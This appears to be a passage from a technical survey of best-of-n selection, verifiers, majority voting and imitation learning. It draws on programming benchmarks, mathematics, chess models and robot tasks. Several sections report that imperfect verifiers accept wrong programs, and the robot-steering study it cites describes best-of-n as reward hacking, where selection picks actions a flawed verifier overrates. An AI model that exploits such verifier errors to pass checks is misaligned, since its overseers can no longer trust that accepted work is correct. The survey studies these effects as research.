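Now suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the verifier accepts good attempts at rate t and bad ones at rate f. A random attempt is good and accepted with probability pt, and bad and accepted with probability (1−p)f. The probability that an accepted attempt is good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1−p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), so an accepted attempt is correct about 50% of the time. Drawing more attempts makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but doesn't change this percentage.

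If the program submits one of the accepted attempts at random, it submits a good one about 9% of the time after 10 attempts, 44% after 100 and 50% after 500. With an exact checker, the figures would be 10%, 63% and 99%. False positives hardly matter at 10 attempts, because the verifier will probably accept no bad ones. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the chance of success by at most n·f, compared with a verifier that has the same t but accepts no failures.

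The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted attempt is good are the odds before the check, p/(1−p), multiplied by t/f. With p = 1%, an accepted attempt is 99% likely to be good only if f is about one in 10,000. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, f must be about one in a million for an accepted attempt to have even a 50% chance of being good. So a verifier can bring out a rare skill only if its false positives are at least as rare as the skill. The same arithmetic applies to false reports of software flaws, because most of the code a model searches contains no flaw an attacker could use.

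### A test with programming exercises

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers later added many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the added ones. The models ranged from CodeGen, trained only to imitate, to GPT-4o, also trained with reinforcement learning. Most models produced 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and at least 50 per MBPP exercise.

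One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen wrote a program that also dropped the decimal part of each number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Those models couldn't match GPT-4o on these tests, however many attempts they made.

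Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts would be best if a correct program earned 1 point, finding no passing program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed incurred a penalty. The best number was often below 10, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

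Later attempts do worse because, as with coverage, the easy exercises are soon finished. The paper gives approximate figures for Llama 3.1 8B: the success rate is 87% on the 58% of exercises that are easy and 13% on the rest, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt is harmful on balance.

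This advice depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong program is no greater than for having no program, extra attempts can't hurt in this setup. Accuracy also fell much more slowly for the Code Llama and Cohere Command models, so with low penalties their best number of attempts was much higher.

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that the chance that a wrong program passes the original HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two concern different rates. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a larger share of them pass the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If t = 1, a model that succeeds 10% of the time with f = 1.5% is right in 88% of its accepted attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time with f = 31% is right in 97%.

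Mathematics has a similar problem when the verifier checks only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that ended in the correct answer and found faulty reasoning in many of them. More sampling didn't solve this problem, which inflated coverage more than the other measures.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and verifying

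Verification also costs money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between drawing more attempts and checking each one more carefully. Iyengar's SPLIT method measures success rates and verifier errors on a small set of tasks with known answers, then predicts the best division of the budget for new tasks. Across mathematics, science and programming tasks, its best version came within 0.7 percentage points of the division that turned out to be best. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For example, with a very small budget on a mathematics benchmark, the strongest model was too expensive to run even once, while three attempts by a smaller model solved 36% of problems.

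Taking the majority verdict of several judges raises the accuracy of accepted attempts only if it lowers f/t. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen AI judge with nine such calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate with 64 attempts by 4.8 points. On the MATH-500 problems, they made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there fooled at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake.

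Strict checking can also hurt when there are few attempts. On the software repair tasks, a verifier that rejected every fix it scored below 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% with only one attempt, because some of the rejected fixes were correct and there were no others to use instead. With more attempts, stricter checking was worthwhile.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) concludes that at realistic compute budgets, verifiers that only output a score are more efficient than those that generate text to judge an answer, because generating that text takes compute that could be used for more attempts.

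Stopping early also saves compute. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing attempts until one passes a threshold is more accurate than best-of-n for the same compute, although the two methods are equally accurate with unlimited compute. In Iyengar's simulations of a programming benchmark, stopping at the first accepted program saved 5–25% of the budget for about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point on average.

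Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with little compute generally can't predict results with a lot. Best-of-n with a large n depends on the very highest scores, which a small trial rarely reaches. The outcome then depends on the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds, which *ROC-n-reroll* takes from the verifier's ROC curve, a plot of t against f as the threshold changes. In Iyengar's example, picking the answer with the highest score from a system called Weaver gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, better than selection by the AI judges. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge.

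In practice, most of the gain comes from the early attempts. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that after 10 attempts, the median accuracy curve was within about 3 points of its best value.

### Selection by majority vote

Majority voting needs no verifier. It samples many answers to the same question from the model and returns the most common one. This works only if answers can be compared directly, so it suits numerical answers but usually not essays.

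With enough attempts, the vote almost always picks the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5%, the vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, although a single attempt would have been right 30% of the time.

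Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive an upper limit on voting accuracy, equal to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. To measure it, they sampled 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had further training after imitation. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%. So for over 40% of the problems, a correct answer was among the attempts but voting didn't select it.

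Going from 27% to 45% is still a large improvement for a method that needs no outside information. Voting works because correct answers agree with each other while mistakes are often scattered, the same noise-cancelling effect Cunningham describes. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so much of the vote's success came from problems where the correct answer was the most common one but not a majority.

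This limit on selection doesn't apply to coverage, which keeps rising with more samples until only blind spots are left. Selecting with an exact checker can turn that rise into higher accuracy, but voting can't. A reward model usually falls in between, depending on how well it ranks the answers.

Bay and Yearick also describe a limit on estimating a model's accuracy, which has nothing to do with choosing an answer. Some problems are much easier than others, so repeated attempts at one problem give little information about the rest. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem, n attempts per problem give as much information as

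n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent attempts, which is never more than 1/ρ. They found values of ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 on two mathematics benchmarks, so even 10,000 attempts per problem were worth only about two. Someone who wants a better estimate should add more problems instead.

The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Attempts at any one problem were very nearly independent, as the coverage formula assumes. The limit applies only if the problems represent a larger population. Sarkar and Baichoo point out that a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. If the aim is to measure accuracy on that list alone, differences between questions need not add uncertainty, and more attempts at each question keep improving the estimate.

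### What softer selection recovers

Soft best-of-n reduces the damage from overrated attempts by not always taking the top one. It picks attempt i with probability

exp(β·s_i) / Σ_j exp(β·s_j),

where s_i is the attempt's score and β sets how strict the selection is. With β = 0 every attempt is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

If scores lie between 0 and R, the soft rule can make an output at most e^(βR) times as likely as in a single attempt, however large n is. With βR = 2, this limit is about 7.4, so a fault that occurs in one attempt in 1,000 affects the result at most 0.74% of the time. With ordinary best-of-n, the same fault could become almost certain. The limit also applies to a brilliant attempt that occurs once in 1,000, so the soft rule gives up most of the gain from rare skill.

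Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, work out when this trade is worth making. They assume that the scores, the true rewards and the error in the scores are all bounded. Ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee if the verifier is accurate, but an intermediate β can have the better one if the verifier makes mistakes and its worst error is sufficiently larger than its typical error. These guarantees are upper limits on the loss, so a better guarantee doesn't mean a better result in every case. In their experiment with a small language model, quality fell at large n when a weak reward model did the selecting, and the soft rule reduced the decline.

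Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested soft selection in simulated robot tasks, where they could control the verifier's errors (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, 2026). The robot's model is of a type usually trained on demonstrations. They used step-level selection. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 movements, and the verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress.

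Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Ordinary best-of-75 raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulator and 47.0% with faulty ones. Some individual tasks went much worse. With 10 cm of random error in the predicted positions of objects, the robot handed over a soda in 5 of 10 trials when it chose among 5 movements, but in only 1 of 10 when it chose among 75. Filtering out movements the verifier predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem, because larger sets of movements contained more unsafe ones that it predicted to be safe.

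With a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and with errors in object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The first two results are better than those of ordinary selection with an accurate simulator. That may be because the verifier looked only five steps ahead, so its scores were an imperfect guide to the whole task even when the simulation was right. The best β differed for each type of error, and Khattar and colleagues identified it from results on the same tasks, so someone who had to choose β in advance would probably gain less.

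## Experiments in which the demonstrators' skill is known

Testing whether a model outperforms its demonstrators requires knowing how good the demonstrators were. This is hard to determine for a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, but easier in chess, where players have ratings, and in simulations, where the experimenter can create the demonstrators. In the experiments below, the models that produce the attempts learned their tasks by imitation. Reinforcement learning is used mainly in the verifiers, some of which used rewards to learn which actions tend to succeed.

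### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues proved the ceiling on exact imitators. If each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question, the model that best predicts their answers averages their probability distributions, so its expected score is the average of the demonstrators' expected scores.

A program can get past this ceiling by changing how it samples from the model. At a temperature of 1, it samples according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely outputs, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most likely one. If the model learned from a crowd, that is the output the crowd produces most often, so sampling at a low temperature works like a vote.

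For example, suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. An exact imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near 0 it plays that move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures beat the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely output does. That condition holds for a single demonstrator who is right apart from random slips, and for a group in which each member is reliable on one kind of question and guesses on the rest, as long as the test mixes the kinds of question.

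Researchers trained small language models on written records of chess games from lichess.org. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths.

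The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Under the usual rating formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%, so the 1000 model was far better than anyone it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass their demonstrators, which is consistent with the proof.

Most of the gain came from a minority of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but make different blunders, because a vote removes blunders that only a few players would make.

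The 1500 model did not surpass its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Voting can't remove mistakes that most of the players share. In positions that came up often, the moves in the 1500 dataset were indeed less varied than those in the other two. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful models also reached only about 1500, so perhaps models of this size can't learn to play much better than that from written moves alone.

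### Simulated demonstrators with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues had more control because they invented both the facts and the demonstrators. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced its people and places with fictional ones, so that no model could know the answers in advance. Each simulated demonstrator wrote short paragraphs from its own copy of the database, which contained some errors. The researchers trained a language model to imitate these paragraphs, then tested it on completing facts from the error-free database.

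The model could outperform its demonstrators in three ways. One was by taking a vote among them, which had also worked in chess. When each demonstrator knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a GPT-2 model trained on 100 demonstrators got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the demonstrators.

A model can also outperform its demonstrators by learning each subject from its specialists. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill selection", although no verifier is involved. Even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts, the model was almost always right if there were enough demonstrators and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

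For two demonstrators, a and b, there is a simple condition. Let r_a and r_b be their expected scores on a question, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the training answers to that question that each of them wrote. An exact imitator can beat both only if the average of

(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. The proof takes two lines. The imitator's lead over a is the average of g_b(r_b − r_a), and its lead over b is the average of g_a(r_a − r_b). Both must be positive, so their sum must be too, and the sum is the expression above. In other words, whoever is better at a question must tend to write more about it. If both write equally often about everything, the expression is zero and the ceiling from the chess paper returns.

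The hardest way was to combine facts that no single demonstrator knew. A question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, when one demonstrator knew the country and another knew its capital. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Training on more varied phrasing raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%, because a demonstrator could then have answered each half of the question. Of the three results, only this one had output beyond every demonstrator, but a person who had read both demonstrators' paragraphs could also have worked out the answer.

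Neither study uses a verifier to judge quality. The nearest thing to one was a rule in the chess games that gave the model five tries to produce a legal move. The results therefore show that an imitator can beat its best demonstrator without selection, but not what selection adds. Selection depends on variety among the attempts, which voting removes. At a temperature of 0 all the attempts are the same, so a verifier has nothing to choose between.

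### Choosing actions by their estimated value

Expected-Max Q-Learning, or *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020), adds a verifier. The researchers used recordings of simulated robots that list each situation, the action taken and the reward received. They trained one model to imitate the recorded actions and another, the verifier, to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Only the verifier learns from rewards. At every step, the program samples n actions from the imitator and performs the one with the highest estimate.

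The estimate has to take into account that the program will select again at the next step. Training therefore looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max(Q(s′, a′₁), …, Q(s′, a′ₙ))],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′₁ to a′ₙ are actions sampled from the imitator in that state. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that exactly one set of values satisfies this equation, and that it gives the true value of acting by best-of-n at every step.

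With n = 1, the program has only one option, so it behaves exactly like the imitator. As n increases, the program's expected reward never falls, and it approaches that of the best strategy limited to actions the imitator has some chance of taking, provided that the best of those actions are not vanishingly rare in any state.

They also bound how far a finite n can fall short. Let Δ be the largest gap in any state between the value of the best available action and the expected value of the best of n samples. The total shortfall is at most Δ·γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, because a small loss can recur at each of many steps. If the best action always has a probability of 10%, fifty samples all miss it about 0.5% of the time, and multiplying by 99 gives a bound of about half the largest difference in value between two actions. With 100 samples the bound drops to about 0.3% of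 that difference.

The table compares EMaQ with plain imitation on some of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Plain imitation | EMaQ | n used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 27.2 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 46.2 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, mixed demonstrations | 52.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| Four-legged robot, simplest maze | 59.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | none worked |
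| Robot hand turning a pen | 24.5 | 27.9 | 128 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because they use whichever n turned out best on each task. The difference on the pen task is well within the variation between runs. No value of n gave any success in the medium maze or larger ones.

The most direct comparison with a demonstrator uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The demonstrator chose its actions at random and earned a total reward of about 0, while choosing the best of five random actions at each step earned about 2,000. But random actions contain no skill to amplify, and nearly all of the skill came from the verifier, which learned from the rewards what random actions led to. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the mathematics of selection but weaker evidence about imitated skill.

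A larger n sometimes hurt performance, although in theory it never should. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried values from 5 to 400. Performance rose with n on several sets of recordings, but it tended to fall on recordings that mixed a half-trained program with a fully trained one. The value estimates are unreliable for actions unlike any in the recordings, and an imperfect imitator that proposes many actions is likely to include one that is badly overrated. The same error gets into training, because the equation takes a maximum over n samples and passes an inflated value back to earlier steps.

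The choice of imitator also mattered a lot. When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched to a type of model that earlier researchers had used, performance dropped, in most cases below that of an older method, and it never rose steadily with n. But without selection, the two imitators performed almost identically.

### Actions that the imitator never learned

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how two imitators can perform equally well alone but not under selection. An imitator learns from a limited number of demonstrations. If a demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time in a certain situation, 50 recordings of that situation have a 61% chance of not including it. In that case, an imitator that copies the recorded frequencies gives the action zero probability, so drawing more samples will never produce it.

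They prove that, with too few demonstrations, there are tasks where even perfect selection from such an imitator does worse than the demonstrator at least half the time. The guaranteed loss is small, since an action missing from the recordings is usually one the demonstrator rarely took. But selection gets much of its gain from rare actions. In the tasks used for the proof, no number of trial runs with the imitator is enough to learn a near-optimal strategy.

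Neural networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, but if the imitator takes an action a tenth as often as the demonstrator did, finding it still requires about ten times as many samples. Adding random actions everywhere is a poor solution because it also harms performance in situations where the imitator already acts well. To avoid this, the random actions have to be so rare that finding the missing action takes a great many samples.

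Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety only where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. In the simplest version, the imitator adds one to the count of every possible action. If the demonstrator took the same one of four actions all three times, plain imitation gives that action a probability of 100%, while the new method gives it 57% and each of the others 14%. After 300 identical demonstrations, the new method gives 99% and 0.3%. For real robot movements, which can't be counted this way, they train many predictors on resampled demonstrations and add noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree.

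They then tested both imitators with and without selection. The verifier was a value estimate trained on the outcomes of 2,000 trial runs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Simulated task | Plain imitator | With selection | New imitator | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 71.0 | 68.1 | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| Moving a can | 43.1 | 76.9 | 44.7 | 84.5 |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 17.9 | 54.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 |
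| Average of 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 63.4 |

On the kitchen tasks, the two imitators performed about equally well without selection, but selection added 14 points to one and 40 to the other. A test on the lifting task suggests that this gap came from the candidate actions rather than the verifier. Selecting among the new imitator's actions with a verifier trained on the plain imitator's runs gave 82.7% success, while the reverse combination gave only 29.4%.

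Selection also made the plain imitator slightly worse at lifting, and with a verifier trained on only 1,000 runs, it cut success from 71.0% to 59.4%. A verifier's mistakes can lower success more when the imitator already succeeds most of the time.

The same comparison on a real robot arm used ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. Selection raised the plain imitator's successes from 3 to 5 out of 20, and the new imitator's from 7 to 13. The numbers are small, but selection helped, as it did in the simulations.

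None of these figures shows a robot beating its demonstrators. Imitators in robotics are often much worse than the people they copy, because a small slip puts the robot in a situation no demonstration covers, where it is likely to slip again. In the worst case, this performance gap grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks only in proportion to the number of demonstrations. People who operate the arm by remote control can presumably fit a nut on a peg most of the time, so when selection raises success from 18% to 54%, it is probably recovering skill lost in the copying.

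### Best-of-n on robots in 2026

More recent work shows how much depends on the verifier. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, kept the type of imitator and the best-of-n step the same and changed only the value estimate. A standard verifier predicts the future reward of an action directly. Theirs learns how likely the action is at each possible level of future reward, z, and then uses Bayes' rule:

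p(z | s, a) ∝ p(a | s, z) · p(z | s).

The action's score is the average of z under this distribution. The advantage is that the verifier learns in detail from every recorded action, not only from a single number measuring the outcome.

The imitator proposed four or eight actions at each step. The new verifier raised average success from 86% to 98% on a group of simulated tasks with a robot arm and several objects, and from 32% to 41% on a 4-by-4 button puzzle. It made no real difference on a task with two cubes (66% and 65%). Plain imitation scored 5%, 0% and 2% on the same three groups, but comparing against these scores exaggerates the benefit of selection because the plain imitator was a simpler model that can only represent actions clustered around a single point.

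None of the twelve methods compared succeeded more than 2% of the time on eight tasks from the two largest puzzles. Neither selecting from a handful of candidates nor training a model directly for high reward helped on these tasks.

Swerdlow and colleagues also used the same verifier more aggressively, by training a model to shift its actions in whatever direction raised the score. On the 4-by-4 puzzle, that model peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-n kept improving to 40%. Best-of-n can only choose actions that the imitator proposes, which limits how much it can improve but also gives it fewer chances to find actions that the verifier badly overrates.

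A verifier can work without learning from rewards. Zhang and Shah, in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, used general-purpose robot models trained on large collections of demonstrations. Before each task, a vision-language model uses a picture of the scene to draw the path the gripper should follow. The robot model then generates five short movements at a time, and the program picks the one that stays closest to the path. The comparison takes less than a millisecond.

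On four real-world tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, average success rose from about 37% to 58%, with 50 trials per task. A value estimate learned from rewards helped less. A method that chose among simple pre-defined movements instead of an imitator's proposals never succeeded on any of the tasks. In simulation, Zhang and Shah tried up to 128 candidates and found little gain beyond eight. The improvement was largest on the hardest task, stacking blocks. Zhang and Shah suggest that the robot model's proposals vary more when its predictions are uncertain, which gives the verifier more to choose from. The amount of variety also limited the gain in the chess experiment, although the method there was voting.

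### Imitating what selection kept

Selection can also come before imitation, as in Carey's quantilizer experiments. The baseline in these experiments was a model that imitated all the demonstrations, so they show only indirectly how a model that imitates the selected ones compares with a typical demonstrator.

On the hopping robot task, imitating only the top 1% of demonstrations clearly helped, but less strict selection helped little. The flawed score used for selection measured how far the robot leaned forward, while the true aim was to keep going and cover distance. Leaning forward correlated with doing well in the human demonstrations, so selecting by the flawed score still picked out good runs. Selecting before training also leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations and only 9 of the 901 for driving a car up a hill. This may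 partly explain why quantilizers did slightly worse than full imitation on the car task.

Models can avoid this shortage by producing more data themselves. Zhang and Shah collected 656 simulated runs that had succeeded with the help of their verifier, and trained the robot model to imitate them. Without selection at run time, its success rate at stacking blocks rose from 31% to 59%, and its average over four tasks rose by about 10 percentage points. On real robots, training on selected runs worked about as well as training on the same number of new human demonstrations. With 50 runs of the carrot task, the success rates were 70% and 65% respectively, a difference of one trial in 20.

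Training a model in this way is close to reinforcement learning, because the model imitates its own best attempts and not only people. Swerdlow and colleagues did something similar on six simulated tasks, where the imitator kept learning from actions that best-of-n had chosen. Average success rose from 67% to 99%, but the verifier was also learning during that time, so the gain can't all be attributed to the imitator. Repeated rounds can raise an output's probability much more than a single round can. One round of best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, but if the model learns to reproduce what was selected, the next round starts from the higher probability. Three rounds with n = 10 could therefore make a rare success up to 1,000 times as likely, but they could do the same for any failure that the verifier mistakes for a success.

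## Tests on programming and mathematics problems

A computer can check the answers to many programming and mathematics problems, so researchers can use them to measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts and how much of that gain remains when a verifier picks the answer. These problems are less useful for comparing a model with its demonstrators, because the demonstrators' skill at the same problems is unknown. Contests partly make up for this by ranking models alongside people.

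### Coverage with up to 10,000 attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of problems. GSM8K and the harder MATH contain mathematics questions with short answers. MiniF2F requires proofs that the program Lean can check. CodeContests contains problems from programming contests, and SWE-bench Lite contains real bug reports from software projects. The models made as many as 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt takes many steps of searching and editing code.

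Drawing exactly k attempts per problem would give a noisy estimate of coverage at k. Brown and colleagues instead drew a larger number N, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt:

1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, a random set of 5 includes a correct one 78% of the time.

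| Model and problems | Training | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | Imitation only | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | Imitation only | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | Imitation only | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | Further training | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model beat the best single-attempt system at the time the study came out, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. The two imitators in the first two rows improved by a factor of more than 200. The Pythia models solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts, so there were no correct answers to select. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had seen less code in training.

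Coverage rose slowly and steadily because the problems differ in difficulty, as explained earlier. Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape. If one Llama model needed ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40% coverage, other Llama models also needed about ten times as many, although they reached 20% after different numbers of attempts.

Many attempts from a small model can be cheaper than one from a large model. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per bug, for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per bug, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With equal computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

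These comparisons leave out the cost of recognising a correct attempt. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, lists three common reasons why such results don't carry over to a working product: researchers count success before anyone has chosen an answer, they use information that the product won't have, and they leave out some of the costs. All three can apply here. A company fixing a new bug may have no test for the right fix, and writing one costs money.

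The tests in these collections are sometimes wrong. When Brown and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Lite tests repeatedly, the tests for 11.3% of the problems sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same program, although leaving those problems out made little difference to the results. CodeContests has false negatives, the opposite of the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues studied. For 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected programs that the collection lists as correct, often because they accepted only one of several valid outputs. On such problems, some of the later successes may be programs that happened to produce the output the tests accept.

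### The gap between coverage and selection

GSM8K and MATH come with answer keys, which researchers can use to measure coverage, but new questions have no key. Brown and colleagues therefore also tested three ways of choosing an answer without one: a majority vote, the attempt that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per MATH problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

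Rare correct answers can't win a vote. A reward model could in principle pick them out. The one used here ranked highly for reasoning on a standard test of reward models, but it failed to do so, and almost all of the 9,900 extra attempts were wasted.

The gap between coverage and the accuracy of selected answers was still large in 2026. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 441 hard geometry problems, with 16 attempts at each. They had fine-tuned the model to imitate solutions that reached the correct answer, so an answer check had already influenced its training. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time, and coverage was 68.9%. A vote weighted by a trained verifier's scores raised accuracy to 38.0%, less than a third of the possible improvement.

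Selection did worst when only one or two of the 16 attempts were correct. The problems that extra attempts add to coverage mostly have very few correct attempts, which is why the gap between coverage and selection tends to widen as n grows. In these tests, selection had almost stopped improving within 16 attempts, while coverage was still rising.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an imitator can judge its own attempts. It used only base models, which makes it one of the more direct tests of the amplification argument. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and then scored them, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of all the answers. With nearly all scoring methods, the smallest models gained nothing. With some methods, larger models recovered a larger share of the possible improvement.

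Song and colleagues also let one model judge another's answers. On GSM8K, a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters gained 0.6 percentage points by judging its own answers, but 21.6 points when the 72-billion-parameter version judged them. The large model gained 2.3 points from judging itself and lost 3.1 when the small one judged it. The biggest gain came from a judge much more capable than the model it judged, and anyone who has such a judge could ask it the question directly. Without outside help, imitators improved only slightly on their own typical answers.

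### Results in programming contests

The table lists well-known results in three kinds of contest. Codeforces is a website that holds regular programming contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams.

| System and contest | Programs generated | How the system chose | Result |
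|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, 10 Codeforces contests in 2021 | Up to a million per problem | Example tests, then clustering; up to 10 submissions | Top 54.3% on average |
| OpenAI o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | Clustering and a learned score; up to 50 submissions | 49th percentile |
| OpenAI o3, IOI 2024 problems, tested later | 1,024 per problem | The 50 that took the most computation | Above the gold medal threshold |
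| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | Not disclosed | Another model and a simple rule; up to 50 submissions | Behind only 5 of 330 people |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Not disclosed | The system itself | 12 of 12 problems; best human team 11 |

AlphaCode is the closest of these to an imitator. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained it first on public code from GitHub, then on programs people submitted to contests. The training wasn't pure imitation, because the submissions were labelled correct or incorrect and the model was always instructed to write a correct one when competing. The second stage also used a form of reinforcement learning that lets a model concentrate on the kinds of solution it already gives high probability instead of copying all of them.

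To vary its programs, AlphaCode wrote half in Python and half in C++ and included a random difficulty rating and random topic labels in each prompt. It then ran every program on the example tests printed with the problem, which eliminated about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, many of which did the same thing, so a second model generated new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It submitted up to ten programs, one from each group, starting with the largest group, so the selection worked like a majority vote on what the programs do.

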